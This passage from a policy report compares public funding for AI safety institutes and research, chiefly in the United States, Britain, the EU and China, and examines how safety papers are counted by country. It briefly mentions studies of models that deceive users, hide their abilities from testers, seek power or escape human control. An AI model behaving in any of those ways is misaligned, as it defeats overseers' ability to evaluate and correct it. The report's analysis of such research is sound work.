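| EU AI Office | About €9 million, if €46.5 million covers five years | About 125 | Enforce EU rules on general-purpose AI models and support AI policy | Can demand information, evaluate models and fine developers | Money 2024, staff 2025 |
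| Canada | C$10 million | Not reported | Fund and carry out research on the risks of advanced AI | None | 2024 |
| Japan | Not reported | About 23 | Develop tests and guidance | None | Undated |
| South Korea | Not reported | About 30 planned | Test AI, do research and advise on policy | None of its own | 2024 |
| Singapore | S$10 million | Not reported | Research and test AI safety | None | 2024 |
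| Australia | About A$7.5 million, if A$29.9 million covers four years | Not reported | Test AI and advise ministers and regulators | None | 2025 |
| France | No separate budget at launch | Staff of four existing bodies | Coordinate research and evaluation | None of its own | 2025 |
| India | Not reported | Not reported | Coordinate research at universities and other partners | None | 2025 |

The Japanese staff figure comes second-hand from the blog veda.ng, which also reports that the Japanese government has promised to double the institute's size and budget. Several of the other figures date from the institutes' first announcements, so they don't reflect any later increases or cuts in funding.

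Even so, most of the known budgets are surprisingly similar. Canada, Singapore, Australia and the EU each provide between $5 million and $11 million a year on these assumptions, and the United States falls in the same range. Only Britain provides much more. The American budget of about $10 million is close to what a government with an institute typically spends, so the gap with Britain is weak evidence that the US government is unusually relaxed about AI. The similarity suggests that governments are copying one another or funding a small office of a standard size. If each had worked out how much spending the danger justified, the budgets would probably differ much more, given how much the economies differ in size.

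### What an institute adds to a budget line

An institute is harder to end than a grant programme. A ministry can let a programme lapse by not advertising another round, but to close an institute it has to dismiss the staff, cancel agreements with companies and explain the decision. The American center, for example, survived with a new name and mission, as MeriTalk noted, even though President Trump's administration took office hostile to much of his predecessor's AI policy. Some officials in the new administration evidently thought the government needed people who could test AI.

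The center has survived, but its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a new director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The center still had no permanent leader in November. A commerce secretary could also reorganise it without Congress repealing any law, which is one reason Obernolte wants to put it into law. South Korea's institute is more secure because the country's AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for one. The turnover at the US center did not affect its $10 million, so its budget alone would have made it look stable.

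Access to models is also worth more than its cost suggests. A government can buy computers and hire researchers, but only a company can let those researchers test an unreleased model or remove its safeguards for an experiment. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute evaluate their models in 2024, when it had at most $10 million. The EU AI Office has a right to evaluate models under the AI Act, so it depends less on companies' goodwill. An unfunded institute with good access could learn more about loss of control than a large grant programme whose researchers can use only public models.

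Testers' findings are better evidence of access than an agreement is. Transformer reports that OpenAI's account of its 5.6 model and Anthropic's accounts of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. If the center's staff had found as much as their British colleagues, the companies would probably have credited them at least once, though the center may have reported its findings privately or tested for things that the companies prefer not to describe.

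Unlike a budget, a written mandate can show which danger a government has in mind. If one institute received $10 million to study bias and another received $10 million to study runaway AI, an observer could tell them apart only by reading their mandates. A mandate is most informative when officials had to argue about its wording. The June amendments to Obernolte's bill are therefore a better guide to Congress's thinking about autonomous AI than the $20 million a year, an amount the bill's sponsor considered wrong.

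### What an institute can hide

Headcounts can mix researchers with regulators. The EU AI Office has 125 people, more than most of the institutes in the table, but only some of them work on safety. Others enforce the AI Act, write guidance, promote European AI or coordinate with national authorities. A lawyer who prepares a case against a developer may do more to prevent an accident than another researcher would, and the EU's willingness to fine companies is strong evidence of some kind of concern. But counting enforcement as research would make the EU appear to rely on safety research, which it has mostly left to others.

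The office's true annual budget, by contrast, is probably well above the figure in the table. Dividing €9.3 million a year by 125 people gives about €74,000 each, which would hardly cover salaries, let alone computing. The European Commission must be paying some of the costs from other budgets, or the €46.5 million was never meant to last five years.

Elsewhere, much of the research money goes through other organisations. Canada's institute funds work through CIFAR, a research charity that supports academic scientists, and through the government's National Research Council. Adding CIFAR's safety grants to the institute's C$50 million would therefore count some of the money twice. France's institute brings together the national cybersecurity agency, a computing research institute, a testing laboratory and a government data team, all of which already existed. They can do a good deal of safety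 research without the institute spending anything, so France would appear to spend nothing if judged only by the institute's budget. The same problem arises with India's network of universities.

Some governments may have wanted an institute mainly because other governments had one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Canada launched its institute eight days before the meeting, and South Korea launched its own six days after it. India and France announced theirs on 30 and 31 January 2025, less than two weeks before they co-chaired an international AI summit in Paris. This timing is consistent with governments copying one another, but ministers often make announcements before summits, including about programmes they have wanted for years. Canada had promised its C$50 million in April 2024, seven months before the network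 met.

Membership of the network is weaker evidence of a government's concern than founding an institute. Australia joined in 2024 and didn't announce an institute until a year later, and Kenya joined without one. For such a country, membership takes little more than a few officials' time and brings a seat beside the United States and Britain. Governments' actions after the first meeting are more informative. If Japan does double its institute's staff and budget, it will be spending more than membership requires, since the original 23 people were enough to keep its seat.

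## Public money and institutions in China

The Chinese government publishes no total for its spending on AI safety research, and outsiders cannot work one out. Researchers get public money from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), national science and technology programmes, state-backed laboratories, ministry institutes, and city governments. Few of these publish a separate figure for safety. The evidence supports a rough minimum of 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year for safety research, broadly defined, but no useful maximum.

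The lack of a total doesn't show that officials are indifferent or hiding something, since the American National Science Foundation doesn't publish a safety total either. But the United States also has an institute with its own budget, which gives observers a starting figure, while China's closest equivalent is a network of pre-existing organisations.

### From a funding call to a laboratory

NSFC, China's main funder of basic research, has a 2026 budget of 41.86 billion yuan, or about $5.8 billion at the March 2025 rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar. In August it announced that it would fund more than 69,560 projects in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). One of its programmes deals with "explainable and generalizable" AI, and NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) gives enough detail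 to trace the programme's funding most of the way to a laboratory.

The foundation published the guide on 24 January 2025. A medium-sized grant, which could fund work on making AI systems more reliable, is worth 3 million yuan over four years, from January 2026 to December 2029. Applicants need a senior academic title and experience of basic research, and their employer must be registered with the foundation as a host institution. Postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and people without such an employer cannot apply, which rules out most independent safety researchers. The host institution checks each application and submits it by 20 March.

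Each yuan of the grant goes from the central government to the foundation and then to the university. The rules allow up to two partner institutions, so the professor may have promised 40% of the money to an institute in another city. In that case, the university keeps 0.60 yuan and passes 0.40 to the partner. The full yuan appears in the central science budget, the foundation's accounts and the university's research income, and 0.40 of it appears again in the partner's income. Adding up all four would count 1 yuan as 3.40.

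None of these records has to label the money as safety funding. On the application form, the professor enters the programme's name and up to five codes for the research subject. A study of deception in language models and a study of chemical reactions could both win grants for explainable AI, and an outsider would have to read the projects to tell them apart.

Officials had settled the topics by January 2025, laboratories could start spending the money in 2026, and some results will appear in 2029 or later. Those papers will partly reflect what officials thought was important at least four years earlier.

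### What the foundation's AI programme pays for

The explainable AI programme's stated aims include fixing the poor robustness and poor explainability of deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. That work could contribute to safety research, but the topics for 2025 mostly serve the programme's other aims of supporting China's "dominant position" in international competition and applying AI to science.

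The guide for 2025 lists 17 topics. None mentions alignment, deception, the supervision of advanced AI or loss of control. Five have some connection to safety in the broad sense:

- the theory of deep learning, which includes detecting inputs unlike those a model saw in training;
- combining logic with deep learning to make AI systems more reliable, mainly by automating mathematical proofs;
- AI modelled on the brain, partly to make it more explainable;
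- explainable AI for studying chemical reactions;
- explainable models for diagnosing rare diseases.

A keyword search would find more topics that sound relevant to AI safety. One involves greater "robustness" in the grids that engineers use for physical simulations, another "highly reliable" data storage, and a third the "credible" generation of simulated scenes. The programme's name is also misleading in translation. The Chinese word *kejieshixing* (可解释性) can mean either "explainability" or "interpretability", and NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026), which summarises the following year's calls for the university's staff, uses "interpretable". An observer who knew that interpretability research bears directly on loss of control might count the whole programme as an attempt to prevent it.

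The 11 topics for 2026 are further from safety and include fusion reactors, aircraft engines, scientific imaging and pathology. The closest is a theory of how neural networks change as they learn, which might eventually help researchers understand what a model is doing. The table shows the grants that the foundation planned under both guides.

| Year of guide | Type of project | Number of grants | Yuan per grant | Length | Total yuan |
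|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Cultivation (exploratory) | About 15 | 400,000 | 3 years | 6 million |
| 2025 | Key support | About 6 | 3 million | 4 years | 18 million |
| 2025 | Integration (large) | About 3 | 8–12 million | 4 years | 24–36 million |
| 2026 | Key support | About 5 | 2 million | 3 years | 10 million |
| 2026 | Integration (large) | About 4 | 3–5 million | 3 years | 12–20 million |

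The grants come to 48–60 million yuan for 2025 and 22–30 million for 2026. These figures cover only direct costs, so the total with overheads is higher. The 2026 grants equal 0.05–0.07% of the foundation's budget for that year, or about 0.02% if spread over three years. Both sets of projects should be running in 2027, when the programme will provide about 20–26 million yuan ($2.8–3.5 million). Even if every project counted as safety research, that would be only about a third of what the American center gets.

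A realistic count is much lower. If the 15 exploratory grants in the 2025 guide are divided evenly among their five topics, three will go to the theory of deep learning. With one more grant for each of the other four topics on the list above and one for the 2026 theory project, the total is about 5 million yuan ($0.7 million) in 2027. This estimate is generous because the foundation may not fund every topic and some of these projects would mainly make AI more capable. No topic in the guides is about loss of control, so the programme's visible spending on it is zero.

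The programme's new grants fell by about half between the two guides, while the number of projects that the foundation funds rose by 31%. Neither change is strong evidence about the government's concern over AI. The programme had little safety research to cut, and most of the growth in the foundation's projects came from an extra 12,046 grants for young scientists in every field. If safety researchers won their usual share of those grants, public spending on safety would rise even if no official had considered AI.

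### Safety research outside that programme

The foundation's other calls also include relevant work. Its 2026 programme on intelligent software, for example, has a topic on formal verification of software that combines neural networks with explicit rules. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. The grant for this topic would be small, at about 2.8 million yuan over four years, or nearly $100,000 a year. It may not be awarded at all, because the programme has 13 topics of this size and funding for only about 12 projects.

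Researchers can also propose their own subjects through the foundation's General Program, its largest category, which accepted about 12% of applications in 2025. A professor could win a grant to study whether models hide their abilities during tests, even if no call for proposals had included that topic. Calls therefore show which subjects officials chose to request, but not the safety research they funded because a researcher submitted a good proposal.

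Less is public about the national programme on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence", which opened its first round for 2026 in June. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) covers eligibility and team structure. A project can have up to five sub-projects and ten institutions, and its leader must work on it for at least six months a year. The notice gives no grant sizes, and applicants must log in or contact the university to see the full guide, which lists the topics.

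Projects with up to ten institutions are likely to be much larger than the foundation's exploratory grants. Even one such project on controlling AI agents could cost more than all the safety research visible in the foundation's explainable AI programme. Officials check for overlaps between the programme that funds these multi-institution projects and some of the foundation's larger schemes, and in principle a researcher may take part in no more than two such projects at once. A laboratory can still receive money from both sources, so multiplying the number of laboratories by the size of a typical grant would give the wrong total.

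### The organisations that do the work

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Its Chinese name translates more literally as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which is a better description because it brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose own employees do the research.

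No established public figure exists for the association's budget or staff. Like France's institute, it could cost almost nothing beyond what its members already spend. It gives China a body to send to international meetings. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai reported that the association hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a state-linked think tank warned about the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The plenary is evidence that the organisers wanted to discuss safety in front of an important audience, but a plenary costs much less than a laboratory.

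The Shanghai AI Laboratory does more of the technical work. It co-authored about a tenth of the Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in Concordia AI's July 2026 report, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Its researchers and two partners built PACEbench, a test of whether AI models can carry out realistic cyberattacks. The seven leading models they tested managed some simple attacks but could not get past defences such as web application firewalls (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). Those results date from 2025, and models have since become far better at hacking.

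The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, has argued since 2024 that capability and safety should improve together, along a 45-degree line on a graph. The line describes the results he wants. It doesn't imply that half the laboratory's money goes to safety, because progress on safety may cost more or less than the same progress on capability. The laboratory also builds large models, so even its full accounts would give only an upper limit on its safety spending unless they listed safety separately.

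CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, presents a similar problem. It writes standards, tests models and organises companies' safety pledges, and its AI safety staff work alongside people who deal with telecommunications. It recruits companies for its tests through an industry alliance, so others bear some of the cost. Ding points out in *ChinAI #351* that most of the results CAICT reports don't identify the models. This may make companies more willing to take part, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much testing CAICT has paid for.

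These organisations share people as well as work. Zhou also heads the national standards committee's working group on AI safety. The industry alliance that CAICT leads also conducts security tests, according to AI Safety in China, so the same work by a CAICT researcher could be attributed to CAICT, the alliance or the association. Adding up each body's members to estimate the number of safety staff in China would count some people several times.

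The newest institution is a safety hub that opened in July 2026 at Tsinghua University's College of AI in Beijing. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, attended the launch and found no English-language news coverage of it. He says in the podcast's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026) that the speakers wanted to emulate Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which give safety researchers a place to work together. They planned to send students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing. A European professor who is moving to the city sits on the founding board.

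The hub is stronger evidence of interest in loss of control than most of the funding calls. Researchers at the launch presented work that built on studies by Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, which all test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. But no budget for the hub is public, and a university can open one with existing professors and a few rooms. It is also unclear whether anyone in the central government asked for it. The launch does show that one of China's top universities considers the subject respectable, which may affect what students choose to study long before it affects government spending.

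### Who else could be paying

American safety research developed partly in charities funded by a few rich donors. China has almost no equivalent. Of the 28 leading groups that Concordia AI identified in July 2026, 20 are at universities. Labenz also found that the people doing this work were mostly professors with conventional academic careers. In an October essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers had "basically no money". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* discussed safety funding ten days later, but EconoTimes still found no figure for what independent groups receive.

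Chinese donors give enough to charity that they could fund safety research. Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the company Yishan Data estimate that donations in 2023 totaled 151 billion yuan, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. 0.1% of the research donations would be 14.6 million yuan, more than the minimum estimate for public spending on AI safety. The statistics have no category for AI safety, so its share could be zero.

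Foreign donors face more obstacles. A foreign charity must either register an office in China or carry out temporary projects through a Chinese partner, and the project money has to pass through the partner's bank account. A donor would therefore need an institution's cooperation to fund a researcher in Beijing, even if it could pay one in London directly.

Because charities are weak in China, research by Chinese universities is better evidence of public spending than the same amount of research in the United States. If a professor at a state university publishes on alignment, the state is probably paying the salary, even when no grant mentions safety. The publication is weaker evidence that the state asked for the work, because a professor with a permanent post can change subject in response to students' interest and keep the same government salary.

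### What the Five-Year Plan asks for

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is a better guide to what the central government wants officials to do. Such plans influence budgets and officials' incentives for years. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reviews all 30 of the plan's mentions of AI. The plan addresses safety in several sections, whereas the previous plan had one brief reference to speeding up innovation in AI safety technology.

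It calls for managing risks throughout an AI system's life, with safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also calls for better laws, ethics guidelines and security assessments, and stronger registration of algorithms. The only specific risks it names are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", none of which involves an AI system escaping human control. Emergency response could cover such an escape, or equally a large data leak or a wave of fraud.

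None of the safety passages that Concordia AI describes specifies an amount of funding. The measures in them are also mostly work for regulators. If officials carry them out, much of the cost will fall on agencies that monitor companies and respond to incidents, and little of it will appear in a count of research grants. A government that focused on emergency drills could therefore be more worried than its research budget suggests.

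The plan is much more specific about development. It lists technical priorities such as AI agents and more efficient training, and calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, though the Chinese term is looser. The head of the state planning commission cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030, but there was no comparable target for safety.

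Officials spoke about control more directly at the annual political meetings where the government published the plan. The industry minister emphasised safety and said AI must "remain under the control of people". A delegate, Qi Xiangdong, warned that AI with superhuman abilities could escape human control. Qi chairs a cybersecurity company and called for using AI in cyber defence, so his warning might also help the company's sales. The planning commission promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks, a slightly firmer commitment than it had made the year before.

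In July, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference with a speech calling for faster improvement in safeguards against loss of control and for monitoring and emergency systems to "keep AI under human control". Labenz considers it incomplete to read this only as a euphemism for social control. Xi's words matter more than a delegate's because officials compete to act on them, but a professor applying for a grant still needs a funding call or a sympathetic reviewer.

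### Why CAICT ranked loss of control below data leaks

CAICT has published something rarer than a budget: an explanation of how urgent it considers loss of control compared with other dangers. In a 58-page report in November 2025, it proposed ranking risks by how much harm they would do, how likely they were and how mature the technology behind them was. Concordia AI's account of the report gives these examples:

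| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms already seen in current systems | High | High | Already in use | High |
| Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control linked to AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |
| AI applications that are still proofs of concept | Not specified | Not specified | Low | Low |

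A government that ranked dangers by expected loss would multiply the damage from each by its probability. Suppose a data leak is certain to happen and would cost 1 billion yuan, while losing control of AI would cost 140 trillion yuan, roughly China's annual economic output. Even if the chance of losing control were one in a thousand, the expected loss would be 140 billion yuan, 140 times that of the leak. The leak would rank higher only if the chance of losing control were below one in 140,000.

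CAICT may think the chance is that small in the near term, but it gives no number. More likely, it treats low likelihood and immature technology as two separate reasons to wait, and doesn't let extreme severity outweigh them. Agencies often rank their work this way, and such a ranking is a poor basis for calculating a probability.

The ranking also concerns governance measures, which might mean rules or inspections. An agency could sensibly postpone rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet but pay for research now, because the research may take years. CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. Its own work in 2025, however, was consistent with the ranking. The report includes full results from CAICT's tests of coding models, and in one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The report's discussion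 of loss of control includes no comparable results.

CAICT also observed that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise the dangers of advanced AI and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. This is useful evidence because CAICT runs such tests and had no obvious reason to understate China's work on loss of control.

The ranking predates the incidents at OpenAI. CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark in February 2026, three months after publishing the ranking. By September, China's AI regulator was also warning of the danger, and the national standards committee had issued a third version of its safety framework, Concordia AI's newsletter reported. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described policymakers as preparing for some of the risks that researchers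 at the American company Anthropic had warned about. CAICT might well rank loss of control higher today, but its 2025 ranking remains the better guide to the thinking behind budgets that officials set before the summer of 2026.

### What can be said about the total

There are several ways to put a number on part of China's spending, and they measure quite different things.

| What is counted | Yuan a year | Dollars a year | Main assumption |
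|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control topics in the explainable AI programme | 0 | 0 | Only topics that the guides name count |
| Topics in that programme related to broad safety, in 2027 | Up to about 5 million | $0.7 million | Each such topic wins funding |
| The whole programme in 2027 | 20–26 million | $2.8–3.5 million | Every project counts as safety |
| Twenty university safety groups | At least 10 million | $1.4 million | Each costs the state 500,000 yuan or more |
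| 0.1% of the foundation's 2026 budget | 42 million | $5.8 million | None; the share is only an illustration |

The university groups give the best lower bound for spending on broad safety research. A professor and a few doctoral students could easily cost 500,000 yuan a year, and a group that Concordia AI counts among the country's most important is probably larger. The estimate leaves out the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, every regulator and all military research. It could still be too high if the groups spend most of their time on other subjects or companies pay much of the cost. For loss-of-control research, the evidence shows only that spending is above zero, because public institutions publish such work but don't report its cost.

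Outsiders cannot set a useful upper bound on China's public spending on AI safety because they do not know how much safety research is funded within larger budgets. If safety projects were of average size, 0.1% of the foundation's budget would pay for about 70 of its nearly 70,000 projects. An outsider who had read only the funding calls could easily miss 70 grants, which together would be worth more than the whole explainable AI programme. The budgets of the national AI programme, the state laboratories and the city governments could also each contain tens of millions of yuan for safety.

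It is therefore impossible to say whether China spends more or less on AI safety research than the $10–60 million a year of visible US spending. Lower salaries in China would also distort any comparison in dollars. Sorting the foundation's funded projects by subject, starting with those at the 20 university groups, could narrow the range. It would still miss the salaries and computing that universities and state laboratories provide without a grant.

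## Counting safety papers by country

Outsiders cannot total what China spends on AI safety research, but they can count the papers its researchers publish. They can do this without a government's cooperation and apply the same rules to every country. The main count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, part of a research centre at Georgetown University. It counted 11,829 articles on AI safety from the United States and 6,772 from China for 2019 to 2024. Two years earlier, its data would have shown a much larger American lead, mostly because the Observatory has since changed how it counts.

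### How a count is made

Every count starts with a corpus, a collection of publications to search. The Emerging Technology Observatory's corpus holds details of more than 280 million articles from five sources, according to its *Documentation*. Researchers then have to pick out the articles about AI safety. A keyword search would include a paper on "safe" factory robots and could miss one on models that deceive their users. A classifier, a program that learns to label articles from examples, handles such cases better but also makes mistakes.

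The next step is to assign each article to a country, usually based on its authors' employers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the public website for these figures, explains that if a professor moves from the University of Texas to the University of Tokyo, her later articles count for Japan, whatever her nationality. Multinational companies make this step harder. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) includes Microsoft Research Asia among China's main safety groups, although an American company owns it. It also includes a team at the Chinese company ByteDance whose safety researchers were based in the United States. The Observatory normally takes the country from an organisation's entry in a public registry, so it might credit that team's work to China too.

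Many papers have authors in more than one country. Suppose a paper has two authors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one at Stanford and one at Oxford, and a Tsinghua researcher is listed first. The three common methods of counting give different results for this paper.

| Method | China | United States | United Kingdom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional counting, by author | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
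| First author only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Observatory uses whole counting, which favours countries whose researchers often join other people's projects. *Whose fairness?* (2026) shows that the counting method can change the ranking in research on AI bias. British institutions had an author on 79 papers and Chinese institutions on 60, but China was ahead on first authors, with 51 papers to Britain's 47.

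*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) used fractional counting and found that China produced nearly 36% of all AI publications worldwide in 2025, compared with the Observatory's figure of 25%. The counting method explains only part of the gap, because Hung's figure also covers a single, later year and comes from a different dataset.

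Some counts also apply a citation cut-off to leave out papers that few other researchers use. The Observatory gives separate figures for the most-cited 10% of each year's articles.

### The figures for 2019 to 2024

The table shows the Observatory's current data for the five countries with the most safety articles.

| Country | Articles | Share of world | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles | Share of highly cited |
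|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 2% |

These shares imply a world total of about 56,000 articles. Some of them have no recorded country, which lowers every country's share.

China has caught up more than the six-year totals show. If output in each country grew at a steady rate, China published about 460 safety articles in 2019 and 2,100 in 2024, while the United States went from about 1,500 to 2,500. China's output in 2024 would have been 85% of America's, compared with 57% over the whole period. Growth may have been faster in both countries, because the Observatory's data for the most recent two years are often incomplete.

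The citation cut-off hardly changes the comparison between the United States and China. The United States has 1.7 times as many safety articles as China and 1.8 times as many highly cited ones, and about 14% of each country's articles meet the cut-off. American articles average 48 citations and Chinese articles 36, but most of that difference comes from a small number of very influential papers. Outside the most cited tenth of articles, the averages are about 18 and 14.

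### What the classifier labels as safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory uses a deliberately broad definition of AI safety research, counting work that aims to make AI systems do their intended jobs in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes alignment and the monitoring and control of AI, but also robustness, explainability, bias, and how well AI systems work with people. It excludes most research on privacy, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, and the use of AI to solve other safety problems, such as crime. A paper on whether a medical scanner's software still works in a new hospital could count as much as one on a model that hides its abilities from testers.

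The data have no separate figure for loss-of-control research, and most of the articles probably have little to do with it. When the Observatory first published its safety data, it named some of the field's notable clusters of papers, which dealt with data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and detecting inputs unlike those a model saw in training.

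A broad definition of safety can also change how countries compare, because countries specialise in different parts of the field. *Whose fairness?* found that Chinese institutions accounted for 19.1% of contributions to research on bias in language models and similar systems, but only 1.5% of contributions to general work on fairness. Dropping general fairness from a safety count would therefore raise China's share.

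To build the classifier, the Observatory's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not. Other researchers at the centre independently marked 256 of them, and their labels matched the staff's 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 simple rules, most of them based on particular words, phrases or dates. They used the rules to roughly label a larger set of articles and trained the classifier on those.

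The Observatory tested the classifier against labels made by its own staff. Of the articles the classifier labelled as safety, 73.1% were about safety (its precision), and it found 79.8% of all the safety articles (its recall). If the same rates held for all 56,000 articles, about 15,000 of them would not be about safety, which is more than the American total. The classifier would also have missed about 10,000 safety articles.

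These errors partly cancel out, leaving a true total of about 51,000. But the staff picked some of the test articles because they were likely to be relevant, so precision could be lower across the whole AI literature. The errors may also differ between countries. If a fifth of the American articles and two-fifths of the Chinese ones were mislabelled, the ratio of American to Chinese articles would rise from 1.7 to 2.3, without counting any articles the classifier missed.

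Much of China's research also never reaches the classifier. The Observatory counts only articles with a title or abstract in English, so it excludes papers published only in Chinese. It has also lost access to many Chinese journals, and in its documentation it advises particular caution with figures for China. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a similar warning about the Observatory's figures for AI as a whole. China's total under this definition is probably too low, though outsiders don't know by how much.

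### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

The Emerging Technology Observatory has published three sets of safety figures, each covering six years. The first appeared in *The state of global AI safety research* in 2024, and the second in *Still a drop in the bucket* in 2025. The articles per country in the first two rows of the table are the rounded shares multiplied by the rounded totals.

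| Release | Years covered | Safety articles | US share | US articles | China's share | Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 | 12% | 3,600 |
| 2025 | 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | 13,500 | 12% | 5,400 |
| 2026 | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 6,772 |

The last two American figures in the table can't both be right, so the apparent collapse of American safety research relative to everyone else's may not be real. The 2026 release dropped 2018 and added 2024, when American researchers published more than in 2018. The American total should have risen by roughly 1,000, to about 14,500, but it fell by almost 1,700.

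The explanation is a change of method in October 2025. In *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the Emerging Technology Observatory says it stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, which removed about 7% of the publications from its corpus. It also built a new system for matching authors to organisations and countries, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected many existing ones. The Observatory warned that some counts would fall as a result.

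Losing 7% of the American articles would account for about 1,000 of the missing 2,700. Corrected affiliations are the most likely reason for the rest, since an article the old system wrongly linked to an American institution would no longer count as American. The Observatory hasn't said how many safety articles this affected.

The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, is harder to explain. The only major change the Observatory logged between the first two releases was the addition of new subjects, yet the world total rose by 15,000 and the American total by only about 1,500. Other countries' research was growing quickly, and the later data may also have included more articles with no recorded country. China's share stayed at 12% throughout, which could mean that the figure is reliable or that several errors happened to cancel out.

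An observer who wants a trend should compare years within one release. On that basis, American output grew by 66% in five years. Recounting every year with one fixed method would be better. The Emerging Technology Observatory has made this easier by publishing its classifier's labels for OpenAlex, an open research database. Its *Documentation* for that dataset describes the labels, which anyone could use to repeat the count with fractional counting or first authors only.

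### Concordia AI's shorter list

Concordia AI counts far fewer papers because it looks only at frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models and specialised systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for designing organisms. For its 2024 report, it collected papers and preprints (papers posted before peer review) to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It excluded safety research on smaller models, even when plainly relevant.

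Concordia AI counted an average of six Chinese frontier safety papers a month from April to October 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next half-year. Its count reached about 36 a month by June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, EconoTimes reported. The Cognitive Revolution gives a range of 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. On Concordia AI's count, monthly output roughly quadrupled in two years, though monthly figures can jump around conference deadlines. The Observatory's data imply about 180 Chinese safety articles a month in 2024, roughly twelve times Concordia AI's figure of nearly 15.

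Even this list is broader than loss-of-control research. Concordia AI sorts papers into alignment, robustness, monitoring (which includes evaluations and interpretability) and "systemic safety", which covers the misuse of AI in chemistry, deepfake detection and watermarks that identify AI-generated text. The 2024 list includes a benchmark from Tianjin University that clearly bears on loss of control, since it tested for power-seeking and cooperation with other AI systems. But it also includes one from the Shanghai AI Laboratory with no clear link to loss of control, which tested whether models respected Chinese values such as harmony.

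The rule about frontier models also excludes some work that matters for loss of control. Interpretability made up a very small part of the 2024 list, partly because Chinese researchers often studied models too small to qualify. A method for reading a small model's internal states may work on a larger one, so the list could understate how much interpretability research China was doing.

Concordia AI also identifies key research groups, and changes to its threshold can distort the trend. In 2024 a group qualified if one of its researchers had been among the last two or three authors, who usually led the work, on at least three frontier safety papers. The number of groups fell from 13 to 11 between the 2023 and 2024 reports, but Concordia AI had made the rule much stricter, and it believed that more groups were taking an interest. By July 2026 it listed 28.

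There appears to be no American count that follows the same rules. On The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz estimated that the United States and other English-speaking countries produced between 50 and a few hundred comparable papers a month. This is a personal guess, and its lower end would put them level with China. Two published counts help a little:

- *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found 693 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, or 11 a month. It covered a selection of AI companies and American universities, so it misses much of the field, and the monthly average includes the years before ChatGPT.
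- Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified the papers accepted at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The results imply about 1,290 safety papers worldwide in 2025, or 108 a month, but Silva did not divide them by country.

Concordia AI's 36 Chinese papers in June 2025 would be a third of Silva's monthly average. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Concordia AI includes preprints that no conference has accepted and Silva leaves out every other conference and journal. They still make it unlikely that American researchers publish ten or twenty times as much frontier safety research as Chinese researchers.

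### Safety's share of all AI papers

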